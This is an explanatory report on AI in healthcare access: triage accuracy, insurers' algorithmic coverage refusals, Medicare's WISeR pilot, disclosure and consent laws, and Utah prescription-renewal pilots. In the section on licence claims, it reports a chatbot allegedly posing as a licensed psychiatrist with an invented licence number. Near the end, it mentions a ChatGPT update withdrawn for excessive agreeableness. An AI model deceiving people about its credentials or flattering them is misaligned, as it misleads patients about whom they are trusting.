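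Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2% and over-triage from 8% to 29%, but the studies defined these errors differently. In the Finnish study, the software agreed exactly with a nurse in only 53.7% of 877 assessments and assigned too little urgency in 17.2%. The researchers still counted 97.6% as safe, because they reserved "unsafe" for the widest disagreements. They examined 21 critical cases individually and found that none had compromised the patient's safety. A Canadian tool recognised all ten emergencies in primary care, but with so few cases its true miss rate could be as high as 26%. None of the four studies followed patients over time to see who was harmed.

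Some evidence suggests that automated triage improves access. A general practice near London cut its waiting times by 73% after introducing software called Smart Triage, according to Building Better Healthcare's *NHS study reveals 73% reduction in GP practice waiting times* (2024). The average wait fell from 11 days to three, and more than a million patients can now use the software through the NHS App, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. However, the accelerator supports the software's developer, and a before-and-after comparison at one practice cannot easily separate the software's effect from other changes there. An independent evaluation of AI triage across the health service may provide better evidence. Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues set out the evaluation in July in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage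 and Navigation* (2026).

### Who gets left out?

Alamoudi and colleagues also looked for evidence that triage software serves some groups worse than others. No study had compared its accuracy by age, sex, ethnicity or income, even where the researchers had collected the data, and none had recorded patients' language, disabilities or digital skills. It is therefore unknown whether these tools miss more emergencies in groups such as older people or people who describe their symptoms in a second language.

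Even a study that measured accuracy in every group would leave out people who never finish the form. A blind woman whose screen reader cannot read the form is not counted in the software's error rate, because the software never assessed her. Average waits can hide the same problem. Suppose waits fall from 11 days to three for the 80% of patients who use an online form but rise to 15 days for those who telephone. The practice could truthfully report that its average wait had halved, to 5.4 days.

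Online triage could also help people who have trouble getting care by telephone, such as deaf patients or carers who are free only at night. A health service can find out which effect is larger by comparing waiting times for each group and each route before and after it introduces the software.

### Using a chatbot to decide whether to seek care

Many people now do their own triage with a general-purpose chatbot before they contact a health service. Zikry writes in the Los Angeles Times that one in three Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms and direct their care, double the share a year earlier. In a survey cited by *CARE-Bench*, 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider. These chatbots have no formal role in controlling access to care, but people reassured by a wrong answer may never see a clinician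 who could correct it.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested whether chatbots improve these decisions. In 2024 they gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search.

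| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the right level of care no more often than the control group, and were less likely to name a relevant condition. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read, 16 began with a message that left out important information. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

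The models are now well out of date, and current ones would probably do better. But much of the knowledge was already in the models in 2024 and got lost in conversation, so higher scores on medical exams would not necessarily close the gap. Software that interviews the patient, as AMIE did before appointments in Boston, might close it. The participants were also acting out someone else's illness, and all spoke English and had signed up online, so the study provides little evidence about the people most likely to struggle with a chatbot.

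Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool underestimated the urgency of 51.6% of emergencies and overestimated it in 64.8% of cases that needed only care at home. If both figures are right, changing the threshold for urgency would reduce one type of error but increase the other.

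The figure for emergencies is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, point out that it comes from just four written cases, each in 16 versions. The chatbot also had to answer with one of four letters and could not ask questions. In one of their own experiments, on an asthma attack, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the letter for emergency care in 25 attempts, but it recommended emergency care all 25 times when it could answer in its own words.

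Free-text answers did not always help, however. When the researchers ran the original four emergencies on six other models, under-triage was 17% with letters and 50% with free text. In every free-text failure, the model had advised same-day care. The scale had no such option, so these answers counted as "within 24 to 48 hours" instead of "now". Advising same-day care is a much smaller mistake than telling someone to stay at home, although a few hours can matter in a severe asthma attack.

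Confidence scores offer patients little protection when AI controls access to care. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 psychiatric emergencies that a chatbot had rated as less urgent, all with high confidence. Escalating only low-confidence cases would have caught none of them.

### How a prediction becomes a refusal

An insurer's software can keep a patient from care without giving any medical advice. The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, software that belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, private plans that the government pays to cover people in Medicare.

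Suppose a woman breaks her hip and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation. The software compares her with earlier patients and predicts she will need 17 days. Staff plan her discharge around that date. As it approaches, a reviewer decides whether more care would meet the plan's coverage rules. If the reviewer decides it would not, she receives a notice that payment will end, and she must leave, pay for the care herself or appeal.

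Even an excellent prediction of how long patients need care would be a bad limit on coverage. If half of the patients like her need more than 17 days, a plan that stops paying on day 17 cuts off half of them too early. The dispute is about whether UnitedHealth used the prediction this way. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* repeats a report by the news site STAT that managers aimed to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. For a single 20-day stay, that would be a margin of less than five hours. A spokesperson for Optum, another UnitedHealth company, told Becker's that the tool is only a guide and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

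Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in 2023. The judge threw out several of their claims because federal law overrides state law on Medicare plans, but let them argue that the company had broken its contract. The plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, what it was meant to achieve and how the company rewarded the staff who used it (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data.

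The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the physicians' judgement, and a verdict is still far off. In May the court reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### What happens when patients appeal?

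The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) studied how 19 Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for care after a hospital stay in June 2024. Its report *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers nursing facilities, and a companion report covers two kinds of hospital. The table combines their findings with naviHealth's refusal rates from Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* and appeal rates from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*.

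| Type of care | Requests naviHealth refused | Refusals appealed, all insurers | Appeals that succeeded, all insurers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 14% | 18% | 95% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 68% | 31% | 43% |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 73% | 36% | 36% |

The 19 insurers together refused 120 of every 1,000 requests for a nursing facility. Patients appealed about 22 of these refusals and won about 21, or 95%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the 98 refusals that weren't appealed is probably lower. But if only half of those were mistakes, about 49 people went without care they were entitled to, more than twice as many as won an appeal.

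Some appeals may have succeeded because they supplied paperwork missing from the first request, and an insurer may give way because a dispute costs more than the care. Either way, the patient's care started late, by five to six days on average, according to KFF.

These figures are weak evidence about nH Predict itself. UnitedHealth told the court that naviHealth does not use it for rehabilitation facilities or long-term hospitals, where naviHealth refused most requests. For nursing facilities, the figures cover admission, but a predicted length of stay matters most after the patient is admitted. The inspector general found a high rate of doubtful refusals, but people can make doubtful refusals without an algorithm.

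### Does a required signature change the decision?

Lawmakers have mostly responded by requiring a human to sign refusals. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's AI must also consider the patient's own medical history and may not rely solely on group data, which would rule out basing a discharge date only on other patients' stays. According to Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Arizona has required human review before such refusals since July 2026. State laws like these generally do not bind Medicare Advantage plans, but federal rules forbid those plans from refusing care based solely on an algorithm's output.

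In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off on refusing 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The doctors could hardly have read a patient's file in that time, so their signatures added very little to the software's decisions. Cigna replied that the system dealt with payment for care that patients had already received.

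The success of appeals is also a reason not to rely on a reviewer's signature, since Medicare already required a health professional to review refusals on medical grounds in June 2024. But appeals reveal only the errors that reviewers let through. Suppose software recommends refusing 200 of 1,000 requests and reviewers approve 80 of those 200. Patients would see 120 refusals and might overturn most of those they appealed, even though the reviewers had prevented 80 others. A regulator needs to know how often reviewers reject the software's recommendation and how long they spend on each case to tell whether their signature makes a difference. Insurers rarely publish either figure.

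### Medicare's own experiment

Since January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has also been testing AI review in the traditional public programme. In six states, its WISeR model covers 13 kinds of service, including spinal injections for pain and skin substitutes for wounds. Doctors can ask for approval before treatment or face a review before Medicare pays. CMS requires a licensed clinician to make every decision not to pay.

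Medicare has good reason to check some of these services. Its average spending on each skin-substitute service rose from about $2,300 in 2019 to $21,200 in 2024, according to Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care*. Such a rise suggests abuse, and unnecessary treatment can also harm patients.

The way CMS pays the six companies that run the reviews is harder to defend. They receive a share of the savings. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*, which comes from a critic of the programme, puts that share at up to 25%. According to DLA Piper (2026), CMS believes this will not encourage refusals, because it monitors them and can cut a company's payments or remove it. The digital rights group EFF obtained internal records through a lawsuit and reports that poor quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10% (EFF, 2026). A company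 earns nothing from a refusal if the patient gets it overturned.

If a company wrongly refuses a $1,000 injection and receives 25% of the price, it earns $250, or $225 after the largest quality penalty. If only 18% of patients appealed, as with nursing facilities, and all of them won, the company would still earn an average of about $185 per wrongful refusal. It would earn nothing from an approval, so it has a financial incentive to refuse, although the threat of removal may restrain it.

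According to the records of the programme's first months, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests, and one of them refused more than it approved. CMS expects an answer within 72 hours, but many requests took longer and one went unanswered for 83 days. A third company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software was not ready and that it would approve every request until it was, which was the safest default for patients.

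Use of the services fell in the six states compared with the rest of the country, by 15.0% for spinal injections and 19.5% for the other services, according to HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026). The researchers could not tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Getting approval can also be a burden for patients. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026) reports that Bill Curry, an Oklahoma rancher, spent ten hours on the road for one injection because his clinic had to get permission first.

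In May the Government Accountability Office found that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it, according to Fu (2026) in *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*. Senate Republicans then defeated an attempt to end the programme. CMS still plans to add services and to exempt doctors whose requests nearly always comply, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*.

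### Protections that work without a lawsuit

Patients need a way to reach care without going through the software. In general practice, that means a telephone line or front desk with access to the same appointments, released at the same time, because people who avoid the form would be at a disadvantage if they could book only what was left over. WISeR offers a much weaker alternative, in which a doctor may treat first and face review later, but the same company does the reviewing and the doctor may not be paid.

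A time limit on human review protects patients only if missing it has consequences. Lawmakers could require insurers to treat a coverage request as approved once the deadline passes, which would have ended the 83-day wait on day three. Insurers would pay for some unnecessary care, but they can avoid this by hiring enough reviewers. Possible emergencies need a limit of minutes, and a clinician should call the patient if it is missed.

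A reason for refusing care is useful if the patient or doctor can check and dispute it. For example, a physiotherapist can confirm or correct the statement "You can now climb stairs unaided" the same day. Patients and doctors have nothing to dispute when the reason is "not medically necessary" or a prediction based on similar patients who went home after 17 days.

The right to appeal is valuable because appeals often succeed, but it depends on sick people taking action. A woman recovering from a broken hip may not have the strength to appeal or know that she would probably win. Insurers could keep paying for care already under way until they decide an appeal. Regulators could also have independent clinicians review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, which number 98 in every 1,000 requests, to estimate how many were wrong.

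Published figures can expose problems that no single patient could notice. The HHS inspector general found that insurers refused 40% of nursing-facility requests for people who already lived in nursing homes and 11% of those for everyone else. The gap may have a medical explanation, but nobody could have asked for one without the figures. The inspector general wants CMS to collect data on every request, including which contractor handled it.

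Triage software needs the same scrutiny, although its errors are harder to count. A health service would have to link triage records to later hospital admissions to find patients who were wrongly told to wait. Estimating the error rate for a small group, such as people who need an interpreter, would require several years of pooled data, as it would for DERM's accuracy on black skin. Publishing the number of cases beside each rate would stop readers from overinterpreting a single error or a year without errors.

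## What must patients be told, and when can they reach a person?

Published error rates are of little use to a patient who doesn't know that software handled their case. Suppose an automated voice phones a man a week after cataract surgery, asks about pain and blurred vision, and tells him he needs no further appointment. The hospital may have a duty to tell him that the caller is software, get his consent to software deciding about his follow-up, and give him a way to reach a clinician.

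A hospital that uses AI to phone a patient after an operation can tell him the caller is AI, get his consent, or give him a way to reach a person, and still fail him on the other two. If the call opens with a notice that the voice is AI and ends after the last question, he knows what called him but had no choice about it and has nobody to ask. If he ticked a consent box before the operation, he may not realise that this caller is the software he agreed to. If the hospital gives him a nurse's number but lets him believe he has just spoken to a nurse, he has little reason to ring it.

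### What a clinician sees before the patient does

Many American hospitals use AI to draft replies to the messages patients send through an online portal. The clinician sees the whole draft before it is sent and can edit or discard it. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts. In live pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they used. Many clinicians felt less burdened, but measured time savings were inconsistent.

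Patients are unlikely to recognise these drafts by their style. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which 49 health professionals judged ten replies by GPT-3.5 and ten by doctors. They correctly identified 73% of the AI's replies but only 50% of the doctors', and rated the AI's as more empathetic.

Patients hear what a voice agent says before a clinician can check it. *Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant* (Meinert et al., 2024) tested an agent that phones patients after cataract surgery at two English hospitals. Ophthalmologists supervised the calls and made their own judgements. The software identified patients who needed further attention with 94% sensitivity and 86% specificity. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a problem, it would wrongly reassure three of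 them. If clinicians followed up only the flagged calls, none would review the calls with those three patients.

A chatbot that takes a history before an appointment falls in between. The clinician hasn't seen the questions when the patient answers them, but can read the answers before deciding anything. Patients need to know how much of the chat the clinician will read. A woman who typed that her father died young of heart disease may assume the doctor knows and not repeat it, when the doctor may have read only a summary that left it out.

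Test results often reach patients before anyone has explained them, because American rules generally require hospitals to release results without delay. In a 2023 survey of 8,139 people by Steitz and colleagues, about 96% wanted their results immediately, even if their clinician had not yet seen them. Stanford Medicine has software that drafts an explanation for a doctor to approve, but a patient who pastes the same result into a general-purpose chatbot gets an explanation that no clinician will see.

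### How carefully do clinicians read drafts?

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, gave 20 primary care physicians a simulated inbox in which four AI-drafted replies contained planted errors. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. On average they missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician addressed all four. Because the physicians missed errors more often than they sent faulty drafts unedited, some must have edited a draft without noticing its error. The frequent editing in live pilots is therefore only weak evidence that physicians catch errors.

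A simulation with twenty physicians and no real patients at risk cannot establish how often this happens in practice, where errors are probably rarer. But unedited errors can be serious. In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, by Shan Chen and colleagues (2024), six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's draft replies to invented patients. The doctors judged that about 7% could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one could be fatal. Their edited replies also resembled the AI's drafts more than the replies they wrote unaided, so a draft can influence a clinician who does read it. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that fluent, assured language may worsen automation bias, though the studies it reviewed had not tested this directly.

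### California's notice and its exemption

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, applies when a health facility, clinic or doctor's office uses generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. The communication must include a notice that AI generated it and clear instructions for contacting a human. The notice must appear at the beginning of a letter or email, throughout an online chat, and at the start and end of a phone call. Messages about appointments and bills are exempt, as is any message that a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed".

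The exemption for reviewed messages is sensible in purpose, because a reply that a doctor has properly read and corrected is as much the doctor's as one typed by an assistant. It also rewards clinics that have somebody read the drafts. But if a clinic sends 10,000 AI-drafted replies a month, 100 of them contain a serious error, and its clinicians miss errors as often as Biro's physicians did, about 67 patients would receive a wrong answer with no notice that AI had written it. The exemption also removes the contact instructions, although a patient who got the message through a portal can usually reply.

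Telling patients that AI wrote a message seems to lower their satisfaction only slightly. Cavalier and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory group at Duke University's health system. Respondents slightly preferred the AI-drafted replies. Telling them that AI had written a reply lowered satisfaction by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and over three-quarters were satisfied regardless of who they were told had written it. Although the messages were hypothetical and people who volunteer to advise a hospital may be easier to please than other patients, fear of upsetting patients is a weak reason not to disclose the use of AI.

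However, a notice on every draft would not protect patients from a wrong dose, because most can't tell that it is wrong. Checking whether a clinician reviewed the draft would be more useful. As with insurers' refusals, a regulator could ask how long the review took. A clinician who sent a 200-word draft after four seconds did not read it, and the exemption should not apply. A clinic could also test its clinicians by planting errors in a few drafts and intercepting any of those drafts they try to send.

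### Software that claims a licence

Besides AB 3030, which concerns who wrote a message, California has AB 489, in force since January 2026. It bans titles, letters after a name and phrases that imply the software has clinical authority, according to Hooper Lundy's *California's AB 489 Signed into Law*. According to the Office of Assemblymember Mia Bonta (2025), the bill she wrote would let licensing boards and law enforcement act when chatbots pose as nurses, doctors or psychologists.

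A Pennsylvania case shows the conduct such laws target. In May 2026 the state's Board of Medicine filed a complaint against Character Technologies over a chatbot called "Emilie", according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026). The board alleges that Emilie claimed to be a psychiatrist trained at Imperial College London and gave an invented Pennsylvania licence number. The company says that its characters are fictional and that it displays disclaimers. The complaint is the first action by a state medical board to allege that a chatbot practised medicine.

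AB 489 helps much less when software behaves like a doctor without claiming to be one, as when a chatbot with no title asks about chest pain and recommends waiting until Monday. California's AB 1979, signed in 2026, goes further by barring healthcare providers from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves for a licensed person. That would probably prevent a Californian clinic from copying Utah's pilots. For software that advises clinicians, the July text described in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) required reasonable steps to ensure that clinicians keep "the ability to exercise independent professional judgment". Like AB 3030's exemption, this requirement could be formally met even if clinicians seldom used that ability.

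By mid-2026, 20 states had enacted AI laws affecting healthcare, according to Holland & Knight. Many of these laws focus on disclosure. Legislators also introduced bills on liability for harm caused by AI, but Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026) found that none had passed. The table compares the California laws with a Texas law and Doctronic's agreement in Utah.

| Rule | Must patients learn that AI is involved? | Must they consent to AI deciding? | Must they get a way to reach a person? | Who enforces it |
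|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Yes, unless a provider has reviewed the message | No | Yes, with the same exemption | Facility regulators and medical boards |
| California AB 489 | No, but software may not imply it holds a licence | No | No | Licensing boards |
| California AB 1979 | No | No; it bars AI from deciding alone | No | Medical boards; licensing boards can seek injunctions |
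| Texas, from January 2026 | Yes | No | No | Attorney general |
| Doctronic's agreement | Yes, before the renewal begins | Patients acknowledge a notice | Yes, on request | Utah's AI office, which can end the pilot |

Texas providers can easily meet their disclosure duty with a notice that patients will forget. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* explains that the notice must be in plain language, but may be a link to a web page and is due on the day treatment begins. A patient who clicked past the notice in January may not realise in June that they are talking to software on the telephone.

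None of these rules requires providers to obtain consent before AI makes a decision, whereas EU data-protection law often requires explicit consent for wholly automated decisions. American courts could still reach a similar result through ordinary informed-consent law. Glenn Cohen argued in 2020 that this law gives doctors little duty to mention AI that merely informed their advice, but the case for requiring consent is stronger when software makes the decision. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), New Jersey's highest court held that a patient who agrees to one surgeon and is operated on by another can sue for battery. By analogy, agreeing to let a doctor decide does not count as consent to a program deciding instead.

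### Signing up for an acne prescription

In Nolla's Utah pilot, adults who want treatment for acne download the app, verify their identity and give informed consent before filling in a questionnaire and scanning their face, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). The process takes 10 to 15 minutes and may end in a prescription. They can also use the app to write to a licensed doctor whenever they want, without paying more.

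Utah law requires every such agreement to specify what the company must tell users, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox*. Doctronic's agreement, published by the Utah Department of Commerce, suggests what the state considers enough. Before discussing a renewal, the company must give the patient its name and contact details, explain how it will use her data, disclose that she is dealing with generative AI and tell her how to complain to the state. She must acknowledge this notice before continuing. The clause does not require the company to tell her how often the software errs, whether a physician will check her case or what alternatives she has. Her acknowledgement proves that she saw the notice but does not amount to consent.

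Staged review makes informed consent even harder because the process patients agree to changes over time. The 90th person to join Nolla's pilot gets a first prescription that physicians have approved. If she renews it months later, the software may issue the cream with only a small chance that anyone reviews it. Her original consent does not clearly cover this, so the company should ask her again when the stage changes. It should also tell patients exactly what the review involves, since someone whose skin blisters would want to know how often physicians check prescriptions. In the middle stage, they do so at least weekly according to the company's announcement, as quoted by ABC News, but daily according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

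Holland & Knight reports that the prescription record marks the prescription as AI-initiated and lists the overseeing prescriber's National Provider Identifier, a number assigned to each American clinician. The pharmacist then knows that software chose the cream and whom to call about it. A regulator could also use the identifier to find a physician whose number appears on hundreds of prescriptions a day. The marking works only if people notice it, and Drug Topics (2026) points out that Doctronic's pilot also relies on pharmacists to recognise such prescriptions at the counter. A doctor who later sees only the prescriber's name may assume that a colleague examined the patient.

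### Is consent free when the alternative is a long wait?

Nolla says the average wait for a dermatologist in Utah is 61 days and that 11 counties have no dermatologist, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. HealthDay reports that a visit typically costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month. Patients facing these waits and prices might reasonably feel that they have no choice but to use the app.

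But a bad alternative does not make consent worthless. People with cancer consent to chemotherapy even though the alternative may be death. Patients also have more choice than Nolla's figures suggest, because a family doctor can treat mild acne and pharmacies sell some effective creams without a prescription. Consent is more suspect when the organisation asking for it also controls the alternative. Nolla did not create the shortage of dermatologists. But if a hospital moved half its doctors off its telephone line, so that the wait grew from two weeks to six, and then offered patients an AI appointment the next day, the hospital would have created the pressure to accept. To keep consent meaningful, a hospital should make sure that introducing the software does not lengthen the wait for a clinician.

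People under pressure also need protection from the terms they agree to. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* and Nolla prohibits the company from selling patients' data or using its terms of service to disclaim or limit its liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the software's outputs. These rules do more than a longer consent form would to protect patients who agree without reading because they want treatment.

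### "Talk to your doctor"

Chatbots often end their advice by telling people to talk to their doctor. This may be good advice for someone with a doctor who answers, but otherwise it protects the company more than the patient. Nolla estimates that only about a tenth of Utahns with active acne ever see a dermatologist. AB 3030's contact instructions are more useful because the clinic has to supply a contact, but the law accepts an employee or "other appropriate person", so a receptionist who offers an appointment in six weeks could satisfy it.

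A right to reach a clinician must specify who answers, how soon and what they can do. The clinician must be able to see what the patient told the software and change the decision. Unlike with an appeal against refused care, patients must also be able to reach the clinician before they act on the advice. Nolla's arrangement is fairly good by this standard. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says that clinicians are available by telehealth around the clock and that patients who aren't improving at their weekly check-ins are passed to one. Being able to send a message at any time is less useful if nobody has promised when a reply will come, and no messaging service is suitable for an emergency such as a swollen throat.

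A cheap service may also be unable to afford much human contact. Suppose 1,000 subscribers pay $4.99 a month, a physician's time costs $150 an hour and each message takes six minutes to answer. If 50 patients send one message each in a month, answering them costs $750. If 300 do, it costs $4,500, about 90% of the subscription income. The company would then be tempted to put the message button where few patients find it, or to have another chatbot answer first. Regulators could discourage this by requiring companies to publish how many patients asked for a clinician, how many reached one and how long it took.

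## What keeps care continuous when records are missing or a service ends?

A clinician who answers a patient through an app may have no more information about her than the software had. Doctronic's software has only pharmacy data and the patient's own answers. In May 2026 the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered requiring the company to obtain each patient's full health record before renewing a prescription.

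Besides test results, a full record may show a new diagnosis of bipolar disorder, which matters for someone taking an antidepressant, or a recent pregnancy, during which some drugs can harm the fetus. It may also describe a bad reaction to a single dose. A hospital's discharge summary may show that a doctor stopped a drug whose prescription still looks active in pharmacy data.

### Is the full record needed?

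The office pointed out that other services renew drugs without this information. A Utah pharmacist may dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval if the patient is using the drug, the pharmacy has it on file and it is not a controlled substance. The refill can cover 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Most states allow similar refills. Telehealth clinicians also renew drugs for patients they have never met, usually without records from earlier doctors. Requiring a full record would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than these services.

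But the office conceded that the comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist speaks to the patient in person and may remember them, and an emergency doctor can examine them. Drug Topics gives the example of lisinopril, where a pharmacist can measure the patient's blood pressure and Doctronic's software cannot. Doctronic's renewals are for long-term illness, and the office accepted that past records matter most there, because the patient's kidneys, mood or blood pressure may have changed and the dose may no longer suit them.

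The office set out three options:

- **Option A:** Doctronic could renew a drug only if it retrieved the patient's record through a health data network or the patient agreed to a free telehealth appointment.
- **Option B:** Doctronic would recommend the same two steps and record the reason if the patient declined.
- **Option C:** Nothing would change.

The office recommended Option B. It thought a requirement would add little safety because the formulary already excluded the drugs for which a record matters most, and because conventional renewals often rest on similar information. Recording why patients declined would also produce useful data. The office feared that Option A would shut out people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate.

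The argument about the formulary is weak. The office itself proposed requiring current laboratory results for apixaban and two similar drugs. Someone who declines both the record search and the appointment cannot easily supply those results, so for these drugs the proposal comes close to Option A. The original formulary also included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors adjust using blood tests. The 22.1% figure also overstates how many people Option A would exclude, because a patient with no regular doctor could take the free appointment.

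It is unclear whether Option B now binds Doctronic. In its June presentation, the office mentioned a change to the rules on health records, but the Utah Department of Commerce's list of contract changes covers only the formulary and the conditions for leaving the first phase.

### Old information or missed doses

The American College of Physicians (2026) objects that a refill request is sometimes a chance to notice a worsening condition, a complication or the need for an appointment. Doctronic's early results lend this some support, since the first physician wanted more information before 9% of the recommended renewals. A full record would show a forgotten blood test but not a symptom that began after the last appointment, so the objection supports regular appointments more than it supports retrieving records.

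The same letter warns that wrongly interrupting treatment can also cause serious harm. Stopping apixaban early raises the risk of a clot, and stopping some antidepressants suddenly can cause dizziness and anxiety. But the estimate of 125,000 American deaths a year from missed medication is a poor measure of how many deaths faster renewals could prevent, since it includes people who stop taking their drugs because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness.

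Whether to require a full record before renewing a prescription depends on how many patients the requirement would leave without their drug. Suppose 1,000 people ask to renew a blood thinner for 90 days, and requiring a full record would prevent one serious harm among them. Suppose also that one in 100 people left without the drug is seriously harmed. The requirement would be worth having if it left 50 people without the drug, because it would cause an average of 0.5 serious harms, but not if it left 200 without it, because it would cause two.

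Doctronic could avoid most of this conflict by immediately renewing the drug for 30 days and requiring the record or an appointment before the next renewal. Nobody would go without the drug while the company looked for their record. Patients would also face only a third of the risk from missing information, if that risk is spread evenly over the 90 days. Some patients would still not provide a record or attend an appointment within the month, and a clinician should call them before their tablets run out.

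### Handing a patient over

August AI's Utah patients can get a refill without contacting the doctor who first prescribed the drug, according to Holland & Knight. This helps when that doctor has retired or has no appointments, but it can leave a practising doctor unaware of what a patient is taking.

Suppose a hospital stops a man's atenolol, which slows the heart, after he faints. His family doctor receives the discharge summary. Two months later the man finds his old bottle and, having forgotten what the hospital told him, asks a chatbot to renew the prescription. The pharmacy data show that he was given the drug before, but not that the hospital stopped it. If he doesn't mention the hospital, the software may renew the drug. His family doctor could recognise the mistake but has no reason to look for it.

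A notice to the family doctor could reveal the error within a day. It should list the drug, the dose, the date the supply will run out, anything new the patient reported and any information the software lacked. To avoid sending doctors too many messages, the service could file routine renewals in the patient's record and send an alert only when something has changed or is missing.

The service should also send an updated medication list to the doctor and the patient. The patient's copy matters most for people who have no regular doctor, because they may have to show it to whoever treats them next. Finally, every unfinished task needs a named person responsible for it. Otherwise, if a kidney test is due in three weeks, the renewal service and the family doctor may each expect the other to order it. If the patient has no family doctor, the service has to keep the task.

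Doctronic could send such notices fairly easily. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the service obtains the original prescriber's details when it checks a prescription and can give them to a pharmacist on request. But the original agreement, published by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, does not require Doctronic to notify that prescriber. It also exempts the software from telehealth providers' usual duty to create medical records and make them available to patients. The company must log every decision, but an audit log is much less useful to another doctor than a short summary.

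### When the software stops or changes

A service can also fail for a few hours or days. A cyberattack on two hospitals in eastern Idaho closed some of their clinics and diverted ambulances, according to an AP item in KFF Health News' *A Minnesota health system withholds care from patients with medical debt*. In February 2024, an attack on Change Healthcare, which processes American insurance claims, disrupted pharmacies across the country for weeks. A renewal service relies on similar connections to pharmacies and record networks, although neither case was a failure of clinical AI.

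How quickly people must take over from the software depends on the task. A patient with ten days of tablets left can wait until the next day for a renewal, so a message explaining the delay may be enough. Someone describing chest pain to triage software needs help immediately, so the service needs a telephone line that still works during a software outage.

An update can do more damage than an outage because the service still appears to be working. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot too agreeable, although the company's main tests before release had looked good. A renewal chatbot with the same fault might accept "I feel fine" when it should ask another question.

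Restoring the previous version prevents new errors but does not help patients who already have their tablets. If a service issues 1,000 renewals a week and a faulty version runs for two weeks, up to 2,000 people may have tablets they should not take. At six minutes a call, contacting them all would take 200 hours. The company therefore needs a record of which version handled each patient and enough staff to make the calls.

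### When a company closes

Babylon Health's app included a symptom-checking chatbot and video appointments with doctors. The company was worth $4.2 billion when it joined the New York Stock Exchange in October 2021, according to Telecare Aware's *Babylon Health shuts US operations, goes into UK receivership*. In August 2023 it closed its American operations and put much of its British business into administration, a form of insolvency.

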